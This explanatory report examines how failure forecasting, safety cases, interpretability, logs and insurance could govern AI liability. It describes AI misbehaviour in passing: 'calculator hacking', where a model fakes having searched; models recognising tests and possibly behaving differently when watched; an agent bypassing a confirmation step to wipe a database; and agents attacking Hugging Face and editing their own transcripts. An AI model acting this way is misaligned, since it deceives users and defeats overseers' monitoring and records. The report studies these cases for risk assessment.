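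Kim and colleagues varied the prompts instead, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. By testing troublesome inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer trials. Clustering also matters to insurers because a customer whose work often involves the troublesome input will have a failure rate far above the average.

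In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their method needs only a model's answers, so an outsider could use it on a commercial product. But they generated the prompts artificially and warn against reading the results as rates in real use. An underwriter could use such figures to compare two models, but not to set a premium.

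### Extrapolating from ordinary failures

Another approach is to measure near misses and project the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating the probability *p* that each test prompt produces a harmful response, even if it has not yet done so. They convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. In many cases these lie close to the line

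*log S(ψ) = aψ + b*

where *S(ψ)* is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Extending the line gives a forecast for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.

The method works only if the trend continues beyond the test set and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that turn out to be most dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that these conditions can fail on real conversations. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, so an insurer that relied on it would have charged too little. In one case, chosen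 to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the trend. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 and also made the worst failures less severe. An insurer might reasonably prefer a model with predictable failures, even at the same average failure rate. But the improvement on the toxic prompts was much smaller, typically a factor of about three. Training on known prompts also cannot guarantee a good forecast for a kind of prompt nobody has thought of.

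### When tests do not resemble real use

All these calculations apply to the test conditions. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate after release unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make testing more like real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next response.

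The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more useful where rates changed substantially, which is when an insurer most needs a warning.

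The main study left out business accounts and coding agents, where many insured losses would arise. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding work, another model simulated these files and services, and an AI judge could not reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. An outside expert without OpenAI's records could use the public WildChat dataset instead, but forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data.

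Models can also recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own past sessions, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It was far less likely to mention a test unprompted, and recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently during it. But the possibility that it does limits what testing can show. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would recognize the tests and behave well throughout. It would then pass at least 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for passing (dangerous versus safe) could never fall below 0.3. A juror who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was dangerous could not reasonably go below 23%, however many tests it passed.

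Simulated deployment greatly reduces this problem because most of the conversations look real, but it can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### What goes into a safety case

For catastrophes, the required level of safety may be far higher than any test can measure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample objective of less than a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, establishing this from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event. A developer therefore has to argue that it meets the objective by combining test results with reasons why the catastrophe could not easily happen.

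Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to include an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. The right-hand column applies all four parts to the coding agent.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Customers who use the agent's standard tools with the confirmation step switched on |
| Objective | Fewer than one wiped database per 100,000 jobs |
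| Arguments | The agent cannot delete a database without confirmation, and users rarely confirm by mistake |
| Evidence | Code review, test logs and records of what users approve |

The argument makes a demanding objective easier to reach. If the agent tries to delete a database in one job out of 1,000, and users wrongly approve one such request in 100, the failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester can measure each of those rates with thousands of trials rather than hundreds of thousands. But the calculation assumes that the agent cannot bypass the confirmation step, and at PocketOS a powerful access token gave an agent a way around it.

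### Turning red-team effort into expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of a safety case for misuse. It concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The developer pays a red team to get the assistant to answer a set of dangerous requests, and records how long each success takes. If a red teamer is banned, the developer adds time to reflect the effort of opening a new account.

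The developer then estimates how the extra time would affect real attackers. Expected harm per year is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success. If an attacker needs 30 days of work with an unprotected assistant, and the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards takes another 60, the same chance of success arrives only on day 90. Many attackers will have given up by then.

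Suppose experts expect 50 attempts a year, with $1 billion of damage from each success.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | $50 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | $500 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | $100 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $50 million a year to the risk, and the developer releases it only if that figure is below a threshold chosen in advance. Red teaming informs only the last row. The number of attempts, the damage and the other chances of success come from expert judgement, helped by tests of what the unprotected model can do. If there were actually 500 attempts a year, the added risk would be $500 million, even with the same red-team findings. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

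The safety case also depends on claims that the formula leaves out:

- The red team is at least as skilled as the novices it imitates.
- Its requests are representative of what attackers would ask.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.
- The developer will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is approaching the threshold.

For the last of these, Clymer and colleagues simulated an attack that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in days. The claim about behaviour in tests is now weaker. It rested partly on the observation that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, which is harder to rely on given that GPT-5.2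 can tell tests from real conversations.

Outside reviewers have begun to examine developers' safety arguments and have found some of the evidence lacking. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim, which is different from finding that the risk was high. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to scheme against its developers. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reviewers found that the test results only weakly confirmed the stronger versions of those claims.

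### The safety engineers' criticism

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and acknowledges that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work. It also describes how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, a danger that an official review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

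Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to start before training, record each hazard and what the developer did about it, and continue until the model is retired.

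Habli and colleagues add that a safety case should cover the whole system in which a model operates. The PocketOS accident supports this, because a sound safety case for the model alone could still have omitted the fact that the backups were stored with the live data.

An insurer could infer much less about risk from a complete record of an AI model's training decisions than from a similar record of an aircraft engine's design. Engine makers can check their design methods against decades of flights, but AI developers do not yet know which of their training decisions prevent rare failures.

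### What courts and insurers could do with one

A safety case helps a court mainly by recording the developer's reasons and assumptions before an accident. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop adding precautions only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safety case written to that standard would list the precautions the developer rejected and explain why. Otherwise, a jury deciding whether the developer took reasonable care would have to piece this together from emails.

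If a developer promised to respond to new attacks within a month but took four months, the plaintiff can quote the developer's own estimate of how quickly the danger would grow. The plaintiff can also ask what the developer did to check the weakest assumption in its safety case.

A safety case gives an insurer a bound on the risk and the conditions under which it holds. The insurer could write those conditions into the policy, for example by suspending cover if the developer switches off a safeguard or fails to update the case after a major change to the model. The bound is less useful for setting the premium, because a cautious developer will choose pessimistic figures at every step. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be so conservative that they "cry wolf".

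A stated bound can also be far too low if the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10 million per year, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If the true chance would then be one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the stated bound. To reduce it, the developer would have to make a flaw in the argument less likely, and running more tests of the same kind might not do that, even if they find no problems.

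## What interpretability would have to show

Running more tests of the same kind cannot reveal a flaw that none of them triggers, but looking inside the model might. Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a response. They look for patterns in those numbers, called features, that correspond to something a person would recognize.

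The logs of an accident like PocketOS's show which command the agent ran, but they may not show whether the model mistook the live database for a test copy or identified it as live and deleted it anyway. A mistake would suggest that someone labelled the data badly or gave the agent too much access. If the model identified the database as live, the way the developer trained the model is a more likely cause.

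| Question | Internal finding that would help | Cheaper evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What caused this output? | Suppressing one feature prevents the deletion while the prompt stays the same | Replays that change one instruction or permission at a time |
| Was a safer design available? | An internal edit removes the behaviour and leaves ordinary work intact | A comparison with an agent that asks for confirmation |
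| Could the developer have detected the fault? | A monitor that existed before release flags it, with few false alarms | Test results, alerts and staff warnings |
| Do several losses share a cause? | Suppressing the same feature prevents most of them | Replays on the previous version of the model |

### Proving what caused an output

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the coding agent, these would be:

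- **Association:** a certain feature tends to be active before the agent deletes data.
- **Intervention:** changing that feature changes how often the agent deletes data.
- **Counterfactual:** changing that feature would have prevented this particular deletion.

A court needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because PocketOS has to prove what caused its own loss. Most interpretability methods provide evidence only of associations or the effects of interventions. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers' causal interpretations often "outrun the evidence" and that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable.

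An expert with the original model could still get fairly close. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 60 of 200 replays of the PocketOS job. The expert suppresses a feature that seems to mean "this is only test data", keeps the prompt the same, and sees three deletions in 200. If suppressing the feature never causes a deletion that would not have happened otherwise, the chance that it would have prevented any given deletion is

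*1 − (deletion rate with the feature suppressed ÷ original deletion rate)*

This comes to 1 − (1.5% ÷ 30%), or 95%, well above the 50% a civil plaintiff needs. If there were still 36 deletions in 200, the figure would be only 40%.

The expert would also need controls, because an edit that simply broke the agent would also stop it deleting databases. Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper titled *Position*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing what looked like the right pattern inside a model produced the expected behaviour, but so did changing a second pattern at right angles to it. The PocketOS expert should therefore make equally large edits to unrelated features and check that the agent still finishes its other jobs.

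Even if the expert proves that the feature caused the deletion, PocketOS must still prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. To do so, it must trace the feature to a decision, such as a poor choice of training examples, or show that a reasonable test would have found the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, but a court would have to assess their reliability separately.

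### Safer designs, detectable faults and shared causes

An internal edit is a harder design to defend in court than a confirmation step. Joshi and colleagues point out that an edit can suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but fail on unfamiliar ones. Edits would matter more for faults that no simple rule can block, such as a tendency to deceive users.

Proving that a developer could have detected a fault requires less science, because a monitor can be useful even if the feature it tracks accompanies the fault without causing it. But as with any test run after an accident, the method must have been available before release, and the expert must not tune it on the accident. The expert should also count false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of destructive commands and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 commands in a million are destructive, it raises about 10,000 false alarms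 while catching 90 destructive commands. The developer could reasonably argue that nobody would have paid people to check every alarm.

Interpretability evidence is more useful to plaintiffs than to developers. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". A developer that looked inside its model and found no sign of misalignment has some evidence of care, but an underwriter should not lower the premium much because of it.

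Whether losses share a cause can decide how much an insurer pays. Suppose 40 customers each sue the coding agent's developer for $1 million, and the developer's policy pays at most $10 million per occurrence. The insurer pays $10 million if one fault caused all 40 losses and the policy treats that as one occurrence, but $40 million if the losses are separate. With a $1 million deductible per occurrence, the insurer would instead prefer the losses to be separate, because it would then pay nothing.

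An expert could test for a common cause by suppressing the same feature in replays of all 40 accidents. The feature must be specific, because suppressing one that is active whenever the agent runs any command would prevent every deletion even if the accidents had no common cause. Replaying the accidents on the previous version of the model would usually be easier. If 38 of the 40 deletions happen again on the new version and only two on the old one, the update is the likely cause, whatever happened inside the model. The policy must still define what counts as one cause, because experiments can't settle that.

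### The rules on expert evidence

Before a jury in a federal court hears from an expert, the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the side offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The testimony will help the jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
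- The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges four factors to consider: whether an expert's method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate, and whether the relevant field accepts it. The Court extended this approach to all expert testimony in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). Some state courts rely mainly on general acceptance. The latest edition of the federal judges' reference manual on scientific evidence has a chapter on AI. *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI* (Dellefave, 2026) highlights the manual's description of judges as "AI gatekeepers".

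Interpretability does best on testability, because an experiment can disprove an expert's prediction that suppressing a feature will stop the deletions. Yet researchers have not always taken advantage of this. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024 to see whether they disclosed the assumptions behind their causal claims. One such assumption, for the edits described above, is that they do not activate a dormant pathway elsewhere in the model.

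| What Lin and Liu looked for | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| A section devoted to the assumptions | 0 |
| Partial discussion of the assumptions | 6 |
| A test that could have proved the causal claim wrong | 0 |
| Partial checks of how sensitive the result was | 3 |
| A good validation score offered, fully or partly, in place of the assumptions | 8 |

The two papers that clearly separated validation from proof of causation were both critiques of existing methods.

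The audit is small. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person did the coding. A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the papers contain. A result can also be correct even if the paper doesn't state its assumptions. But an expert who relied on these papers could expect to be asked how they ruled out other causes, and would find little in them to help answer.

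The error rate is a bigger problem, because researchers seldom know the true cause of a frontier model's behaviour and so cannot count how often a method identifies the wrong one. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated descriptions of features can score highly even on random structure. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of a model and record how often a method finds them and how often it flags something that is not at fault. That would give a court an error rate, though the rate might be different for faults that arise in ordinary training.

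Peer review is uneven. Several of the audited papers appeared at leading conferences, which suggests that reviewers did not insist on stated assumptions. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. On acceptance, Trout and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on how reliable or mature the tools are. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims and list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks. A judge could reasonably admit a well-controlled experiment on one model and exclude a general claim to have found the model's "deception feature".

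### Translating activations into text

Some recent tools produce readable sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry.

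Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS accident. It revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. An underwriter could use this finding to decide how much to trust a clean test result. PocketOS's lawyers could ask whether the same audit showed any sign of reckless behaviour.

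However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they checked their case studies with independent methods. An expert witness would have to do the same. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that courts may exclude experts who rely on an AI tool without understanding how it reaches its output. Offering the translation without an expert may not avoid the problem, because a proposed Rule 707, discussed in McLane's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, would apply similar reliability requirements to machine-generated opinions.

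Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text. But Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months, including investigations of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

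Lindsey's statement could help either side in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could cite Anthropic's monitors as evidence that a careful developer watches its models' internals. A defendant could quote the warning about reliability when the plaintiff's expert offers a translated activation as proof. These uses are compatible because a monitor accurate enough to justify a second look may be far too unreliable to prove what caused a particular accident.

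### Logs and replays

Ordinary logs can settle many disputes without interpretability. Trout and colleagues give the example of a policy that excludes faults in the underlying model. A claims adjuster can rerun the logged prompts on that model without the customer's own software. The model is probably at fault if the error recurs, and the customer's setup probably is if the error appears only with the customer's instructions. Trout and colleagues think few claims will be large enough to justify even this work, and that interpretability is unlikely to be practical for claims soon.

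Legal scholars Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would also avoid the model's internals. In *Operational Agency*, they propose that courts examine how a system pursues goals, what it can predict and what safeguards it has, then map how its actions connect to the people who built and used it.

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from text and where text falls short. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is strong evidence that the company could have detected the problem, and nobody had to examine the model's activations to get it.

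But METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, though METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed. It also could not query the main model involved, so it could neither replay the incident nor study the model's internals. Companies should therefore store logs where agents cannot edit them, and keep the exact model, its settings and everything it read, including web pages that may later change. An expert can recompute the activations from these records, so nobody needs to save them at the time. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of models it retires, as Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?*

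Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence of an internal state only if that state helped produce the statement. None of the models in the study met this standard. The models were small and the questions were about consciousness, not accidents, but the same objection applies to an agent's apology for deleting a database.

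Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, logs will still record what an agent did but contain less evidence of why, and interpretability will become more valuable in disputes where the reason matters.

### Access, and the record so far

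A plaintiff cannot edit a model's activations without access to its weights, which developers guard closely. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a circular problem in which a plaintiff must justify access with evidence that only access can provide. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 disputes they examined over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. These disputes concerned criminal evidence, and civil plaintiffs can usually demand more disclosure from the other side, but judges may be just as protective of a frontier model.

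Cen and colleagues suggest that courts accept substitutes for access to the weights. A developer might keep the weights secret but let the plaintiff's expert query the model, study user logs and use enough computing power to run many replays. The expert could then answer most questions in the PocketOS case. For questions that require editing the model's internals, the developer could run the expert's experiments on its own computers under supervision.

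No court or insurer is publicly known to have relied on interpretability to decide a case or a claim. The closest recent dispute concerns tests of a model's outputs. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a group of authors asked a California federal judge in August to admit an expert who had used a language model to test whether an AI model memorized their works. Among insurers, the nearest equivalent is AIUC-1's requirement to keep interpretability reports on file.

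An older precedent for looking inside a program is FST, a DNA program whose source code a court ordered disclosed. An audit found that FST left out some weakly informative data, which was not apparent from its documentation. This choice later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A New Jersey court cited the audit's finding in 2021 when it granted access to the code of TrueAllele, another DNA program. FST's auditors could read its rules line by line, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. Even if someone made a convincing finding inside a language model, the case might settle before judgment. Cen and colleagues found that AI cases often settled once court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws.

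## Whether liability and insurance reward safety or paperwork

A developer that expects a court to order disclosure of its model's flaws can fix them or avoid documenting them. Either response reduces its expected lawsuit costs, but only fixing the flaws prevents accidents. Trout considers this gap between liability and harm the most serious way insurance can fail as a form of regulation, because a liability insurer saves money either way.

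Suppose a coding agent causes ten accidents a year, each costing a customer $200,000, and customers win half of their lawsuits. The developer's insurer pays $1 million a year. Spending $100,000 on safeguards would prevent two accidents and save the insurer $200,000. Spending the same amount on lawyers to review everything the engineers write might lower the customers' success rate to 35% and save $300,000. The insurer would choose the lawyers, even though all ten accidents would still happen.

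Under strict liability, customers might win 90% of their cases, and the lawyers might lower that only to 87%. The safeguards would then save $360,000 and the lawyers $60,000. Trout favours clear, strict liability partly for this reason.

Box-ticking is a milder version of the problem. Trout cites research which found that insurers covering employment claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits, not on how to run a healthier workplace. AIUC-1's requirement for guardrails against catastrophic misuse carries the same risk, because documents alone can apparently satisfy it.

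### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. A condensed version of their argument, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains that a government agency usually has to decide whether to require a precaution of everyone, whereas an insurer only has to estimate how much the precaution reduces losses and offer a discount. Only customers who can take the precaution for less than the discount will do so.

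Insurers can also encourage precautions that benefit other people. LoJack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters car theft in general, so too few owners buy it if they consider only their own benefit. An insurer that covers many cars gains when theft falls overall, and insurers often offer LoJack owners a 20% discount.

Insurers can discourage false answers cheaply by accepting most applications as written, investigating only the customers who later make claims, and refusing to pay if an important answer was untrue. A developer that exaggerated its testing could lose its cover when it most needed it. This gives developers a reason to describe their tests honestly, but not to run more of them.

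The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think most of what insurers do merely limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes. For example, a firm might have ten accidents a year without insurance, fourteen after buying it, and eleven once the insurer adds inspections and a deductible. These measures would prevent three accidents a year, but the firm would still have one more than it had without insurance. Trout accepts this baseline and counts insurance as a regulatory success only if accidents fall below ten.

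Competition makes it harder for insurers to invest in their customers' safety. As Abraham and Schwarcz point out, if one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival can offer those customers lower premiums without having paid for the research. Trout adds that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for customers, which may discourage such work. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer wants its own customers to be careful this year, but insurers as a group need risk to persist because nobody would buy policies without it. Other scholars dispute that insurers act on this collective interest.

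Insurance also depends on the threat of lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier AI that insurance without liability would probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' overall risk. For years, companies did not have to report most attacks unless they exposed personal data, so insurers had little information about other attacks, and most early policies covered only data breaches. Even after insurers had built up their own records, past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Ransomware claims surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

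Insurers assessed applicants with long questionnaires that often didn't show how a company had set up its safeguards. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) while an old administrator account still needed only a password. Insurers avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers to less demanding rivals. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

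Insurers also had little good evidence about which safeguards worked. Their claims files could have supplied it, but did not always record which safeguards had been in place. The lawyers whom insurers provided to oversee investigations sometimes did not want that information on record.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes these investigations, drawing on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others. Many customers who call their insurer's emergency number reach a law firm, which hires the investigators and controls what they write. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

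Lawyers heavily edited the reports that did get written. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs, and a former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days about whether to call a server vulnerable. Recommendations were especially sensitive because if a client received nine in writing and adopted three, the other six could become evidence of negligence after the next attack.

Much of the knowledge gained from attacks was therefore lost. Investigators said the worst failures were the least likely to lead to a report, and technical staff struggled to get money for improvements that no outside expert had recommended in writing. Insurers almost never received written findings. A broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not let insurers photograph them. Insurers accepted this partly because they would have to pay for any lawsuit that a report helped plaintiffs win.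 One underwriter overhauled their company's approach to ransomware in 2020 without real data.

These interviews are good evidence that lawyers suppressed information, since the lawyers themselves described doing it. They do not show how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. Several lawyers thought briefing clients orally was enough, but investigators complained that the advice got garbled as it was passed along.

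Other accounts of the same history are more favourable. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses and have agreed to require certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. This shows that insurers can spread a precaution, but it is weaker evidence that they reduced losses, because companies had other reasons to adopt the same safeguards.

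Trout's stronger point is that AI insurers can test what they insure. An insurer can cheaply attack a copy of a coding agent, and the result does not depend on how the developer fills in a form. But the insurer must be willing to lose customers who refuse the test.

### When insurers reduce harm

In Trout's account, insurance has most to offer where firms would otherwise take too little care. Frontier AI fits this description because developers are racing one another, may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and tend to be overconfident. Whether insurers then do anything useful depends on several conditions:

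- The customers are large companies, so the savings justify the cost of close inspection.
- The insurer has a lot at stake on each policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention.
- The insurer specializes in the industry or belongs to its customers.
- The insurer has few competitors, so it keeps more of the benefit of its safety research.
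- The law is stable enough for the insurer to predict which claims it will pay.

Pollution insurance provides some support for this account. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm. In car insurance, drivers who agreed to monitoring for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. A monitoring device records how someone drives, so drivers can improve their scores only by driving differently. Live logs of an agent's actions could have a similar advantage over a questionnaire, provided the developer cannot choose which actions to log.

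Insurers are much worse at encouraging safety when harm takes years to appear. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when some of the responsible companies no longer existed and raising premiums could not undo the exposure. If years of talking to a companion chatbot harmed children's development, insurers would have the same difficulty.

Under negligence, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would raise "the floor, but not necessarily the bar", in Trout's words, because courts mostly compare a developer with its competitors. If one of five developers invents a much better test, the insurer may even prefer that nobody adopt it, because plaintiffs can cite that test against the other four.

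Without strict liability, the market power that lets a dominant insurer pay for safety research could also give it a reason to hold standards down. Trout thinks such an insurer might still welcome higher standards if claims were very high or unpredictable, or if compulsory insurance guaranteed that safer customers would keep buying policies. Strict liability would largely remove that incentive to hold standards down, so Trout's proposal for a single specialist insurer depends heavily on that change in the law.

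Many insurers are leaving the market instead. Allen cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Allen calls this regulating "by withdrawal". A business without cover still has a reason to be careful because it bears its own losses, but no insurer will inspect its agents or reward it for making them safer.

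### Underwriters Laboratories and the Closed Claims Project

Insurers have made good use of technical evidence before. According to Trout and colleagues, they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Its engineers tested electrical products against safety standards, so insurers could rely on the results without examining every lamp and wire themselves.

Fire insurers had a simpler incentive than AI liability insurers do. They paid for a burned building whether or not anyone had been careless, so they needed fewer fires to reduce payouts, and better lawyers or tidier records could do little to help. A lamp also changes little after it passes a test, whereas a developer can change an AI agent overnight.

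Workers' compensation also leaves employers little to gain by hiding carelessness, because they must pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, although machinery and working practices were also changing for other reasons.

The Closed Claims Project is a better comparison for AI, because it grew out of malpractice suits, in which patients must normally prove negligence. Anaesthetists studied insurers' files on closed claims to find common causes of injury. In many cases, a patient had stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. Better monitoring could have prevented these injuries. Trout and colleagues write that the project turned pooled data into best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. Anaesthesia was improving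 in other ways at the time, so it is hard to say how much the project contributed to the fall in deaths.

The method avoids much of the problem with cyber investigations. A closed file can no longer affect the outcome of its case, and lessons from many pooled files can be published without naming the doctors who made the mistakes. Doctors also led the work, so the project did not depend on an insurer's willingness to raise the standard of care.

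An AI version would show how injuries happen but not how often, because closed claims leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Like other records of past AI claims, it would also soon be out of date, though some lessons, such as keeping backups separate from live data, would still apply to newer models.

The files would also have to explain what went wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured technical reports before settling major claims. A few cyber insurers have tried something similar. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that one foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report. Another insurer drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over all such reports.

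### What privilege protects

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with a technical expert the lawyer hires to help give that advice. A separate rule protects work prepared in anticipation of litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If a coding agent deleted data in a test, its developer cannot make that fact secret by telling a lawyer about it.

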